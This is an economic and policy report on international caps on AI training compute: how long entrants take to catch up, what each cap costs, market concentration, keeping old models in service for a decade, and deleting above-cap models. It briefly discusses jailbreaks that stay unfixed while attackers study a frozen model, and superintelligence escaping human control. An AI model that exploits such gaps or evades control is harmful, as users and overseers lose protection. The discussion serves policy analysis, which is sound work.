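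How the limit ends probably matters more than when. Suppose entrants have taken nearly six years to catch up with Grok 4 under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the government then abolishes the cap overnight. A company with 870,000 H100s for research, half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, could pull ahead in about 17 days by repeating Grok 4's entire training run with methods 500 times as efficient. A company with 8,000 H100s would need five years for the same run.

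If the government instead doubled the cap every year, both companies could train at the limit for years. A single run at the cap would not take the smaller company a full year until the cap reached about 10^26 FLOP, which would take between six and seven years. The larger company would still run more experiments in the meantime, but it could not use its extra chips to train a much larger model.

Governments may not get to choose a gradual exit. Astral Codex Ten's post cites the New START nuclear treaty, which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which it says barely lasted two years, as reasons not to rely on an AI agreement for half a century. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines what would happen if Plan A collapsed. The world's stock of compute would have grown about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Companies would also know of published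 methods that regulators had banned. Whoever broke the deal first could use both immediately, and superintelligence might follow within a week.

In Plan A, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. To deter cheating, each side places its data centres where the other can destroy them, and each keeps some chips in storage in the old proportions. If both sides destroyed each other's data centres, the United States would regain its tenfold advantage over China in chips, but China would keep the published methods. Forethought considers this a serious drawback because it fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a global dictatorship.

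Forethought therefore leans towards starting instead with a ban on new chips and chip factories, while capabilities rise slowly through better methods. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips that people had come to depend on. In a follow-up post also titled *Plan A*, the author welcomes a similar version of the scenario and says it would be easier to enforce. Entrants would have the better methods they need to catch up with an old model, but they would be competing for a fixed number of chips, most of which a few large American companies already own.

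## Whether a cap concentrates AI more than having no cap

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, an entrant that needs four to nine years to match Grok 4 has a serious disadvantage. Whether it would do better with no cap depends on how far ahead the leading companies would have pulled and how much it would have cost to follow them.

### Costs and competition without a cap

The largest models cost more to train each year because developers add compute faster than chips get cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance that a dollar of chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives a rise in training cost of about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5.

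Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) made an earlier, lower estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, finding that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Their summary article, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, forecast that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Forecasts like this one suggested that only a handful of companies would soon remain at the frontier. The cost forecast has held up fairly well. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's records up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive known run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. At that rate, the cost has only about doubled each year, though the laboratories may have kept larger runs secret.

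Total spending has grown faster than that. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations within months, so even these companies would need savings or outside money to keep spending at that pace.

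In 2025, Epoch AI expected the growth to slow. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but each tenfold increase seemed likely to add a year of construction, and investors would want returns before paying for the next step. So far, OpenAI's spending has sped up instead. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August, from Anthropic's case, that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Without a cap, the leaders can probably keep outspending everyone else for a while.

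However, they still have close rivals. Five developers were at the frontier of compute in late 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The best score has been rising about 14 points a year, so the four-point gap between the first and third of these models equals a little over three months of progress, though only two companies made the three models.

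Older capabilities spread quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that frontier performance reached consumer hardware within a year.

Revenue is far more concentrated. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. If OpenAI and Anthropic earned equal amounts, and the six Chinese companies did too, a market of just these eight would score about 4,150. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Including Google, Meta and others would probably lower the score, but the market is not very open even without a cap.

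### What a run at each cap would cost

At 40% utilisation an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 takes roughly 700,000 chip-hours. This report has so far assumed a price of $2 an hour, which is now too low. The hourly price on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 (SemiAnalysis, *The Great GPU Shortage*). In mid-October, actual rentals averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median price advertised by providers was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). By 28 November the price was $2.95 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

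Renting compute for the final training run is a small part of what a model costs. If a developer under the cap used the same share of its research compute for final runs as MiniMax (22.6%) or OpenAI (9.6%), its total research compute would cost 4.4 or 10.4 times as much as the final run, respectively.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in three months | Rent at $2 an hour | Rent at $2.95 an hour | All research compute at $2.95 |
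|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | $1.4 million | $2.0 million | $9–21 million |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $14 million | $20 million | $91–213 million |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $9–21 billion |

Developers also have to pay for staff and data. Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Under a low cap, staff could easily cost more than chips. Fifty researchers at $400,000 a year (an invented figure, but a modest salary for this field) cost $20 million, ten times the cost of renting chips for a training run at 10^24. A strict cap lowers the cost of computing but not of good researchers, and the companies with the most revenue can still outbid a newcomer for them. Data could also become more expensive if the law stopped entrants from buying text generated by above-cap models.

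The caps also differ in how long a newcomer would have to wait for chips. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a developer could rent up to about $30 million of computing with almost no delay, enough for a single run at either of the lower caps. Hundreds of thousands of chips often require a new data centre, which typically takes one to two years to build. A three-month run at 10^27 would occupy about a fifth of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Even small rentals have become harder to find since Epoch's estimate. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. A developer that had to settle for H200s, which have the same processing speed and more memory, would have paid more than double, at $6.88 an hour in late November.

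### The case that a cap levels the field

At November's rental prices, repeating Grok 4's training run would cost about $1 billion. If frontier costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, matching the leader's run two years later would cost $12.5 billion. If they only double each year, as in Poleg's data, it would cost $4 billion. A cap of 10^25 would bar the leaders from larger runs that they could afford. A run at that limit costs $20 million today, and would cost about $9 million in two years if chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year.

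The levelling argument is that a ceiling stops the leaders from getting further ahead by spending more on training compute, and lets many developers train the largest model allowed. Many developers seem able to do this under the lower caps, since 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A fall in the price of compute is less certain, since H100 rental prices rose during 2026.

The levelling argument works for future models, but a model already trained above the cap keeps its lead, and the size of that lead depends on the cap. With no cap in force, the best open-weight model is about half a year behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. Under a cap of 10^24, an entrant would trail Grok 4 by four to nine years. Comparing only the lengths of these lags makes the cap look somewhat worse than it is. Without a cap, followers may never catch up because the leader keeps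 improving, whereas under a cap they should eventually catch up, provided the owner can't keep improving the old model.

Buyers would probably prefer the short lag. A model half a year behind the best is good enough for a lot of work, and its maker can charge for it, whereas a model five years behind may sell only for simple tasks. A small developer that far behind could run out of money long before it caught up. So for its first several years, a cap at 10^24 that left the old models in service would probably concentrate the market more than no cap.

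No known model exceeds a cap of 10^27, so newcomers would not have to compete with older models trained above the limit. But a newcomer would need $2 billion for one training run and several times that for experiments. That is still less than OpenAI's compute budget for a single year, and the cost would stop rising, so the cap would probably reduce concentration in the long run. It would do very little in the short run because the leading developers are only now reaching it.

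If competition were the only concern, a cap near 10^26 FLOP might be the best choice, though none of the four proposals sets one there. A training run of that size would cost about $200 million. If training methods became two to five times more efficient each year, an entrant would match Grok 4 in one to just over two years.

Compliance costs are the greatest burden under low caps. Suppose again that the rules cost every developer $10 million a year. That is five times the cost of renting the compute for a training run at 10^24, half the cost at 10^25 and 0.5% of it at 10^27. A government could remove much of this burden by paying for the inspections itself, which would cost little compared with the harm to small developers. Large developers would still have the advantage of faster research.

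### The danger of a race with no limit

Scher and colleagues think the present course "carries far greater authoritarianism risk" than their agreement, because it could concentrate power much more than today's market does. If someone builds a superintelligence and can control it, they argue, that person or group may gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power. A private company would probably build it, perhaps with government agencies and with little public oversight, leaving control with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". A halt would give governments time to set up institutions that could prevent this.

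One objection is that this compares the cap with an extreme outcome. Someone who expects AI to remain a competitive business for the next twenty years would compare it with a market of five well-funded laboratories and many smaller followers, and might well prefer that market to the cap. Scher and colleagues' scenario also requires somebody to build a superintelligence fairly soon and keep control of it, which narrows their claim. They don't think developers are on track to make a superintelligence safe before they build one, and if it escaped human control, no group of ten people would be in charge of it.

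The risk that one group ends up controlling all AI can determine whether a cap raises or lowers concentration on average. Suppose that without a cap, AI normally settles into four equal companies (2,500 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index) but has some chance of ending up under one group's control (10,000). Suppose also that a cap removes this chance but leaves only three equal companies (3,333). The cap then gives lower concentration on average if the chance is above 11%. If the cap only halves the chance, because a secret project might succeed or the agreement might collapse, the threshold rises to 20%. If the cap removes the chance but leaves one owner with three-quarters of the market and a single rival with the rest (6,250), the threshold is 50%.

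All of these figures are invented, and the index is a crude measure for this purpose. It treats a chatbot monopoly as equal to permanent rule by a few people, although regulators can break up a monopoly and such rule may be impossible to undo. Accounting for this difference would favour the cap. The calculation also leaves out the power a cap would give the two governments on MIRI's Executive Council. That power could last too, and counting it would weigh against the cap.

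The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely a controllable superintelligence is in the coming years. Two people who put the probability at 2% and 40% could accept every other number here and still disagree about whether a cap concentrates AI more than having no cap. The person at 2% should worry about above-cap models, and the person at 40% about the race. In both cases the cap should be well designed, because the thresholds of 11% and 50% differ only in how many companies the cap leaves competing.

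### How to tell which side is right

A government could check a cap's effect on competition by counting the companies with a model within seven points of the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about half a year of progress at the recent rate. It should count companies rather than models because one company can own several of the top models. It should also record how many of these companies are newcomers, meaning they had no above-cap model when the cap took effect. Five companies near the top would be good evidence of levelling if three were newcomers, but of entrenchment if all five were incumbents. The gap has to be measured in points because a gap in months would mean something different once a cap slowed the leaders, and a newcomer seven points behind might then need years to catch up.

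Market shares are harder to interpret, because open models can lead in usage while closed models lead in revenue. *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, from the investment firm Galaxy, puts open models at 75% of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, up from 27%. OpenRouter sends customers' requests to many different models and attracts customers who like to shop around, so the figure probably overstates open models' share of the whole market. Even if 75% were right for the whole market, open models would earn only 23% of the revenue if they charged $1 for an amount of text that closed models sold for $10. Revenue is the better measure of who can pay for the next round of research, and usage is the better measure of whose models people depend on.

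The owner's margin on an above-cap model, meaning what it charges minus what the model costs to serve, would show whether it is profiting from scarce quality, as in the earlier pricing example. If the margin stays high for years while legal rivals improve, the entrenchment critique is probably right. A shrinking margin would favour the levelling argument, unless the owner was giving up profit to keep newcomers out.

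Any of these tests could mislead if done at the wrong time. Under a 10^24 cap, both sides should expect incumbents to dominate after two years, so a government would learn very little from a review at that point that only counted companies. The review should measure how fast the gap is closing. If methods improve threefold a year and Grok 4 stays unchanged, entrants should by then have closed about a third of the gap to it on a logarithmic scale of compute. If they have closed only a tenth, closing the whole gap at that rate would take twenty years in total.

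## Living for years with the same few models

Commercial models currently last a little over a year. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 after twelve months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after fourteen. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 in its developer service on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after release. Under a strict cap, the best legal models might have to stay in use for ten years, most plausibly if the law also banned research on better methods. Nobody has run a general-purpose model commercially for that long, so the evidence comes from models a few years old at most.

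### How a model's knowledge ages

A model's training covers events only up to its cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions about daily news and found that accuracy fell gradually in the months before the cutoff. For some models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell faster afterward. Most models struggled with questions about later events even when given the article containing the answer. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on programming with successive versions of software libraries. On the parts of the libraries that kept changing, scores fell by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 after it, while scores on the stable parts stayed flat.

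*Test of Time* (2025) found no such decline in eight frontier models over 26 months, using questions that a language model had written from research papers. A coding benchmark had shown a decline, but it disappeared when the questions were rephrased. So some of the apparent decline probably comes from models having memorised older test questions. A ten-year-old model would probably reason as well as it did when it was new, but its knowledge of the world would be ten years out of date.

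The usual remedy for a model's outdated knowledge is retrieval, in which software searches a current collection of documents and gives the model what it finds. This doesn't require training the main model, so a cap wouldn't restrict it. But old documents stay in the collection. In *HoH* (2025), outdated information had a nearly 50% chance of appearing among the first five results, and it misled models far more than irrelevant passages did. The search software often contains a trained model too, and *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reports that it also drifts out of date. Developers could easily replace that model, because training one with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which every proposal allows.

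### What an update costs

The owner can also train the old model on new text. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 100 billion new tokens (roughly 75 billion words), this takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^11, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 42,000 H100-hours, which would cost around $120,000 at late November's price, a very small expense for a company serving millions of customers.

MIRI's rules cap each post-training run at 10^23 FLOP and require approval above 10^22, so whether a run is legal depends on the size of the model.

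| Active parameters | Compute for 100 billion tokens | Most tokens in one run | Most tokens without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | 2.5 × 10^22 | 400 billion | 40 billion |
| 100 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 170 billion | 17 billion |
| 450 billion (Nesov's guess for Claude Opus 4) | 2.7 × 10^23 | 37 billion | 3.7 billion |

Some of those tokens usually have to be old text, because a model trained only on new text forgets some of what it learned before. If half the mixture is old, the largest model in the table gets fewer than 19 billion new tokens per run. New training can also disturb the behaviour that post-training produced, so the owner may have to repeat some of the post-training. Repeating Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run in full might exceed the limit by itself.

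Keeping a model up to date would be much harder if the limit applied to its running total instead. Ten yearly updates of the 100-billion-parameter model take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and a lifetime total of 10^23 would cover only the first update and two-thirds of the second. A yearly allowance of 10^23 would be more sensible, but over ten years it would add up to 10^24, as much as an entire new model may use, and an owner might prefer to use it to make the model more capable. Inspectors would therefore have to check the training data. The draft already entitles them to see it for any run above 10^22, and they could probably tell whether it contained a year of newspapers or hacking exercises.

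### Flaws that an update may not fix

Many faults can be fixed with little or no training. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Teaching a model to refuse a newly discovered misuse would normally take far fewer tokens than the table allows without approval. Post-training can reduce even some effects of a model's age. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests models that check whether citations are real, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false alarm rate of about 60% on recent papers, although the wording of the instructions can change such rates by 10 to 37 points. A Pro model from the same company with a similar training cutoff did much better, which *HALLMARK* attributes to its post-training.

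Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, are a harder case. Scher and colleagues note that frontier models remain vulnerable to them despite developers' efforts. A lasting fix may require a new training method, but their draft limits training runs above 10^22 FLOP to methods on an approved list, and either the United States or China could veto an addition. Meanwhile, attackers would have ten years to study the same model.

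Defenders would have the same ten years to study the model, which is probably the biggest advantage of keeping an old one. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) concedes that retiring models cuts off research that could still teach people a lot about them. After a decade of use, a hospital could know which kinds of patient record its model misreads and have staff check those, which it couldn't do with a model released last month. Engineers could also keep improving the filters and tools around the model without training it further. Long study should reduce accidents more than attacks, because attackers read the same research and look for whatever remains unfixed.

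### Switching costs and the power of the supplier

People build software around a particular model, so switching to another takes a lot of work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes moving an application from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, which required the developers to expand some instructions from a few lines to a page. A company with a commercial question-answering system reports in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) that model retirements force it to move every product built on the old model about every twelve months. If a cap froze the market, the company would at least avoid this work.

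*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when a model is retired. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and matched 5,139 of them to official announcements. Two people checked a sample of 300, and Kim corrected the estimates because many of the matches were not real replacements. About 82% of replacements came after the shutdown date. The checkers classed only 40% of these late replacements as repairs to a working product, so some of the projects were probably idle. Other programs failed without anyone noticing, including one meant to identify breeds that had answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

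Changing models usually took little work. The median was six added lines for programs that only send instructions to a model, but nearly 700 for those using a fine-tuned version. All the projects that named their new model had to change something anyway, yet only 8% of them moved to another provider. Another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Model owners already seem to have a good deal of power over customers who could leave with little work.

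A long cap has two opposite effects on that power. If a rival's model is just as good, a rough limit on what the owner can overcharge is:

highest yearly overcharge = cost of switching ÷ years the customer expects to use the new model

A customer that faces a $100,000 switching cost and expects the rival's model to last one year will tolerate overpaying its current developer by up to $100,000. If it expects the rival's model to last ten years, it will switch if it is overpaying by more than $10,000 a year. Stable models therefore make switching more worthwhile. But a decade also gives customers time to build more of the fine-tuned systems that are hardest to move. If no lawful rival is as good, the current developer can also charge for the difference in quality.

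A model's owner can change much besides its price. Google set 1 December 2026 as the date it would start answering requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a different model and charging that model's price, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of retirement dates. In January 2027, OpenAI will stop letting its remaining customers create new fine-tuned versions through its self-service system, and existing versions will last only until their base model is retired. These companies made such changes while competing hard with one another, which is a reason to expect more such changes in a frozen market.

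The most serious possibility is that an owner withdraws a model, because under a cap nobody could lawfully train a replacement of the same size. But a cap may also make withdrawal less likely. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number, and it needs the capacity for new ones. An owner with few new models to launch has less reason to retire its best old one, though it might still replace it with a cheaper distilled version. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. That guards against accidental loss, but customers can't use stored weights, and the promise doesn't cover what happens after a bankruptcy.

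OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, but restored the old model within days after users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described dependence on the model for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the loss meant to committed users but not how many people felt it. OpenAI permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, 641 days after its release, with about two weeks' notice (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). By then it accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic (ypyl, 2026, *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026*).

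The protesters of August 2025 could threaten to take their subscriptions to Claude or Gemini. With fewer good alternatives the threat would be weaker, and customers would depend more on legal protection. The cheapest protection may be a long notice period. In Kim's data, 89% of replacements came late when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, against 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services. (That service required a rewrite, which may have encouraged planning.)

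### When many users make the same mistakes

If hospitals, banks and employers all rely on the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. A cap on training compute could make the problem worse by reducing the number of good models. How much worse depends on how different the models were to begin with.

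Models from different companies seem to be less different than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 mostly open models tested on a second set of questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they had different developers and designs.

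Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same data and allowed for the fact that some questions are hard and some wrong answers tempting. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they also show that their method can wrongly attribute shared errors to difficult questions. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, the models looked independent until they added others for comparison. They can't tell whether the models agree because they share weaknesses or because the questions are hard. The reason makes no difference to a patient whom two models misdiagnose, but it does matter when judging a cap. If hard questions cause most of the agreement, extra suppliers would add little protection, and little would be lost if a cap reduced their number.

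A standard formula shows how quickly the benefit of numbers runs out:

effective number of independent judges = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model, so ten copies forecast no better than about 1.4 independent forecasters. If the correlation between models from different companies were 0.4 (an invented figure), ten companies' models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, and three companies' models to about 1.7. Cutting the market from ten companies to three would then lose much less diversity than the drop in the number of companies suggests.

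Most of the research on consequences concerns hiring. In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty employers each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If employers chose at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With language models assigned to employers at random, about 20% got none, and if all employers used one model, 75% would get none. A second simulation modelled hires rather than interviews, with one post per employer. Sharing a model made employers miss more of the best applicants, but the applicants they hired got jobs they liked better. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue on similar grounds that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose, since the number of jobs stays the same whichever algorithm fills them. They add that a flaw is easier to find in a single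 shared algorithm. The objection they take most seriously is that monoculture loses the information that diverse judgements provide.

Their argument works for hiring, where one applicant's loss is another's gain, but a security failure brings no offsetting gain. Suppose each model has a 5% chance a year of developing a fault so bad that its owner must switch it off (again an invented figure). If everyone uses one model, the chance that everyone loses service at least once in ten years is 40%. With two models that fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year at least once in the decade is about 2.5%. The real risk would be higher, because some attacks work on several models at once. Even so, a second supplier is very valuable for hospitals and power grids, and a government that imposes a cap should try to keep at least two suppliers in business.

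### Whether stability is worth the cost

If research stays legal, newcomers may catch up within four to nine years and give customers other suppliers to choose from. If research is banned, customers could be stuck with the original suppliers for the whole decade.

The largest loss from waiting is probably everything that better models would have done, since owners can repair most of the decay in old ones. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is too high. As a crude calculation, suppose doing without new models costs 1% of the world's output each year, or a tenth of one year's output over a decade, and a catastrophe would destroy thirty years of output. A cap that removed the danger entirely would break even if the chance of catastrophe were 0.33%. If the forgone benefits were ten times as large, the break-even chance would be 3.3%.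 This calculation leaves out the deaths in a catastrophe and the lives that better medicine might have saved, and it assumes that the cap works. On these assumptions, a 10% chance of catastrophe would justify using old models for a decade, even if they were badly maintained.

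## Applying the cap to models that already exist

The owner of an above-cap model profits because the law stops everyone else from building one like it but leaves the original on sale. A government could reduce that profit by ending the exemption for existing models. It could ban further training of the old model, limit who may use it or how much, withdraw it from the market after a fixed period, or order the owner to delete its weights (the file of parameters that makes up the model).

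### What each restriction leaves the owner

If training methods improve threefold a year under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, entrants need about 15 years to catch up with Grok 4 when its owner keeps improving it. The owner's margin starts at the earlier figure of 40 a year, and the owner collects about 307 per buyer before the margin disappears. If Grok 4 is frozen instead, entrants catch up in 5.7 years and the owner collects 113 per buyer.

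| Rule for the old model | Years of extra profit | Total per original buyer |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the owner keeps improving it | 15 | 307 |
| Freeze on training | 5.7 | 113 |
| Freeze, and the owner may serve only a quarter of buyers | 5.7 | 28 |
| Freeze, and withdrawal after two years | 2 | 66 |
| Deletion on the day the cap takes effect | 0 | 0 |

A freeze offers the best trade-off, because it removes 194 of the 307 and no customer loses a service. It is also fairly easy to check. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require a data centre to use cables that are fast enough for inference but too slow for training. But the law would need a small allowance for updates and safety fixes, and the owner would probably use some of it to make the model more capable.

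Limits on use can increase the profits of companies that own above-cap models. The figure of 28 assumes a single owner, but under a cap of 10^24 several rivals own such models, and competition should push their prices down towards the cost of serving. Suppose two equal rivals share 100 buyers at a price of about 10 and make almost no profit. If the government lets each serve only 25, neither can take the other's customers, and the price can rise to 50. Each company then earns 1,000 a year (25 buyers at a margin of 40), much like the factories with free quotas. The government could collect that profit itself by auctioning the right to serve customers, but half the buyers would still have to use a worse model.

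An owner that has to withdraw its model after two years still earns 58% of what it would under a freeze alone, because the margin is widest at the start. To cut that share to 50%, the government would have to withdraw the model within 20 months. An owner facing a deadline would also use the remaining months to generate training text for new models with the old one, and could keep using that text afterwards unless the law counted the old model's compute towards the cap.

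Deleting a model ends the profit from it, but the developer keeps its staff, methods, chips and customers. By the earlier estimate, a developer with a million H100s would still improve its methods about seven times as fast as one with 8,000. Its staff would also know which experiments had failed during the deleted model's development, which a newcomer would have to find out for itself.

### Which proposals would restrict old models

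Most proposed caps would leave old models in use. MIRI's draft comes closest to a freeze because it limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list no such hard limit for the other seven proposals they compare. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They describe their permissive choice as an attempt to balance costs and benefits.

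In *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) would also let people keep running existing models because these models are not catastrophically dangerous. He adds that political support for restraint will become harder to win as the economy, the military and private users come to depend on AI, and that a rule leaving current services alone requires everyone to give up less. Lifland and colleagues include the same exemption in their slowdown plan, and they describe serving existing models as the clearest way for companies to earn money from chips they no longer use for training.

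The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a precedent for this kind of bargain. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty proposal, says the NPT lets the nuclear states keep their weapons, tries to stop other countries from getting them, and offers those countries nuclear power as compensation. Countries without an above-cap model could reasonably ask what compensation they would get.

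The clearest text for a retroactive cap is in an older paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Its proposed treaty would have countries prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, with no exception for systems that already exist. Miotti may not have meant the ban so broadly, since his summary of the treaty mentions only development. His companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), gives three reasons for setting the cap so low: GPT-4 already did better than most people on the bar exam, several experts expected human-level AI within a few years, and better methods would keep making models more powerful at the same compute. Neither paper gives a separate reason for banning possession, but the treaty borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans keeping chemical weapons as well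 as making them.

Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, far more than existed in 2023, so the same proposal would now remove many more models. Miotti's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, sets a cap a thousand times higher, which no known model exceeds. Aguirre's cap in *Keep the Future Human* is equally high, but because it applies to a model's outputs as well as its training, and he wants it to be adjustable, lowering it could affect models already in service. Some campaigners go further and want governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model, because no experiment can prove that such a system will stay safe forever.

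Governments have applied caps to existing equipment before. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships that it listed by name. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. Both treaties required the largest cuts from the countries with the most weapons, and a retroactive cap on models would likewise fall hardest on the leading developers.

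### What users and owners would lose

If a government withdrew every model above 10^24 FLOP on one day, nearly all the leading products would disappear, and the best legal replacements would be years behind. Buyers would lose least if one company owned all the withdrawn models. In the pricing example, buyers gain 50 a year whether they pay a sole owner or choose a capped model, so they would lose only the cost of switching. If competition between owners had already raised that gain to 90, they would lose 40 a year. The leading companies of 2026 do compete, so users would lose a good deal.

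American owners would probably demand compensation under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Their claim might fail. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing without paying brewery owners, and a government could likewise argue that it was preventing a danger rather than acquiring a model. That argument would be awkward if the cap's drafters had said that existing models were safe to use.

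A government might prefer to pay anyway, to avoid years in court. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion after it closed nuclear reactors sooner than an earlier law had allowed. With AI, it would be hard to decide which profits to compensate. The owner in the example would ask for the 113 per buyer that it expected to earn under the freeze, or 2.8 years of its current margin. But the margin lasts that long only because the cap keeps newcomers out. Without a cap, a commercial model lasts about fourteen months, and a margin that shrank evenly to zero over that time would bring in about 23 per buyer. For a company that earns $10 billion a year from its above-cap models (an invented figure), compensation would be $28 billion by the first method and $6 billion by the second. Paying the higher sum would give the incumbent the cash value of the advantage that the government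 was trying to remove.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

Inspectors can watch a shipyard cut up a battleship or check that a chemical weapons plant is gone. Most of the 97 plants that governments have declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention have been verifiably destroyed. MIRI's draft treats AI chips the same way, counting even a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

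Model weights are much harder to account for. Barnett puts the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to copy over a gigabit connection. Training also creates many copies, because developers spread a model across many chips and save versions along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, an owner might extract the weights from its own hardware by measuring physical signals such as the chips' power use. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and it is not feasible for weights that have already been published.

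Domestic regulators have accepted less certainty. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models trained on users' photos and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A sworn statement can work where employees may report a lie and a court can punish it, but neither China nor the United States would accept one from the other about a model with military uses.

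Proof of deletion matters less for competition than for safety. A company can't secretly sell a model to millions of customers, so a ban on selling it would work even if a copy survived. The owner could still gain a smaller advantage by using a hidden copy for research or to write training text. But a single hidden copy of a dangerous model might be enough to do great harm.

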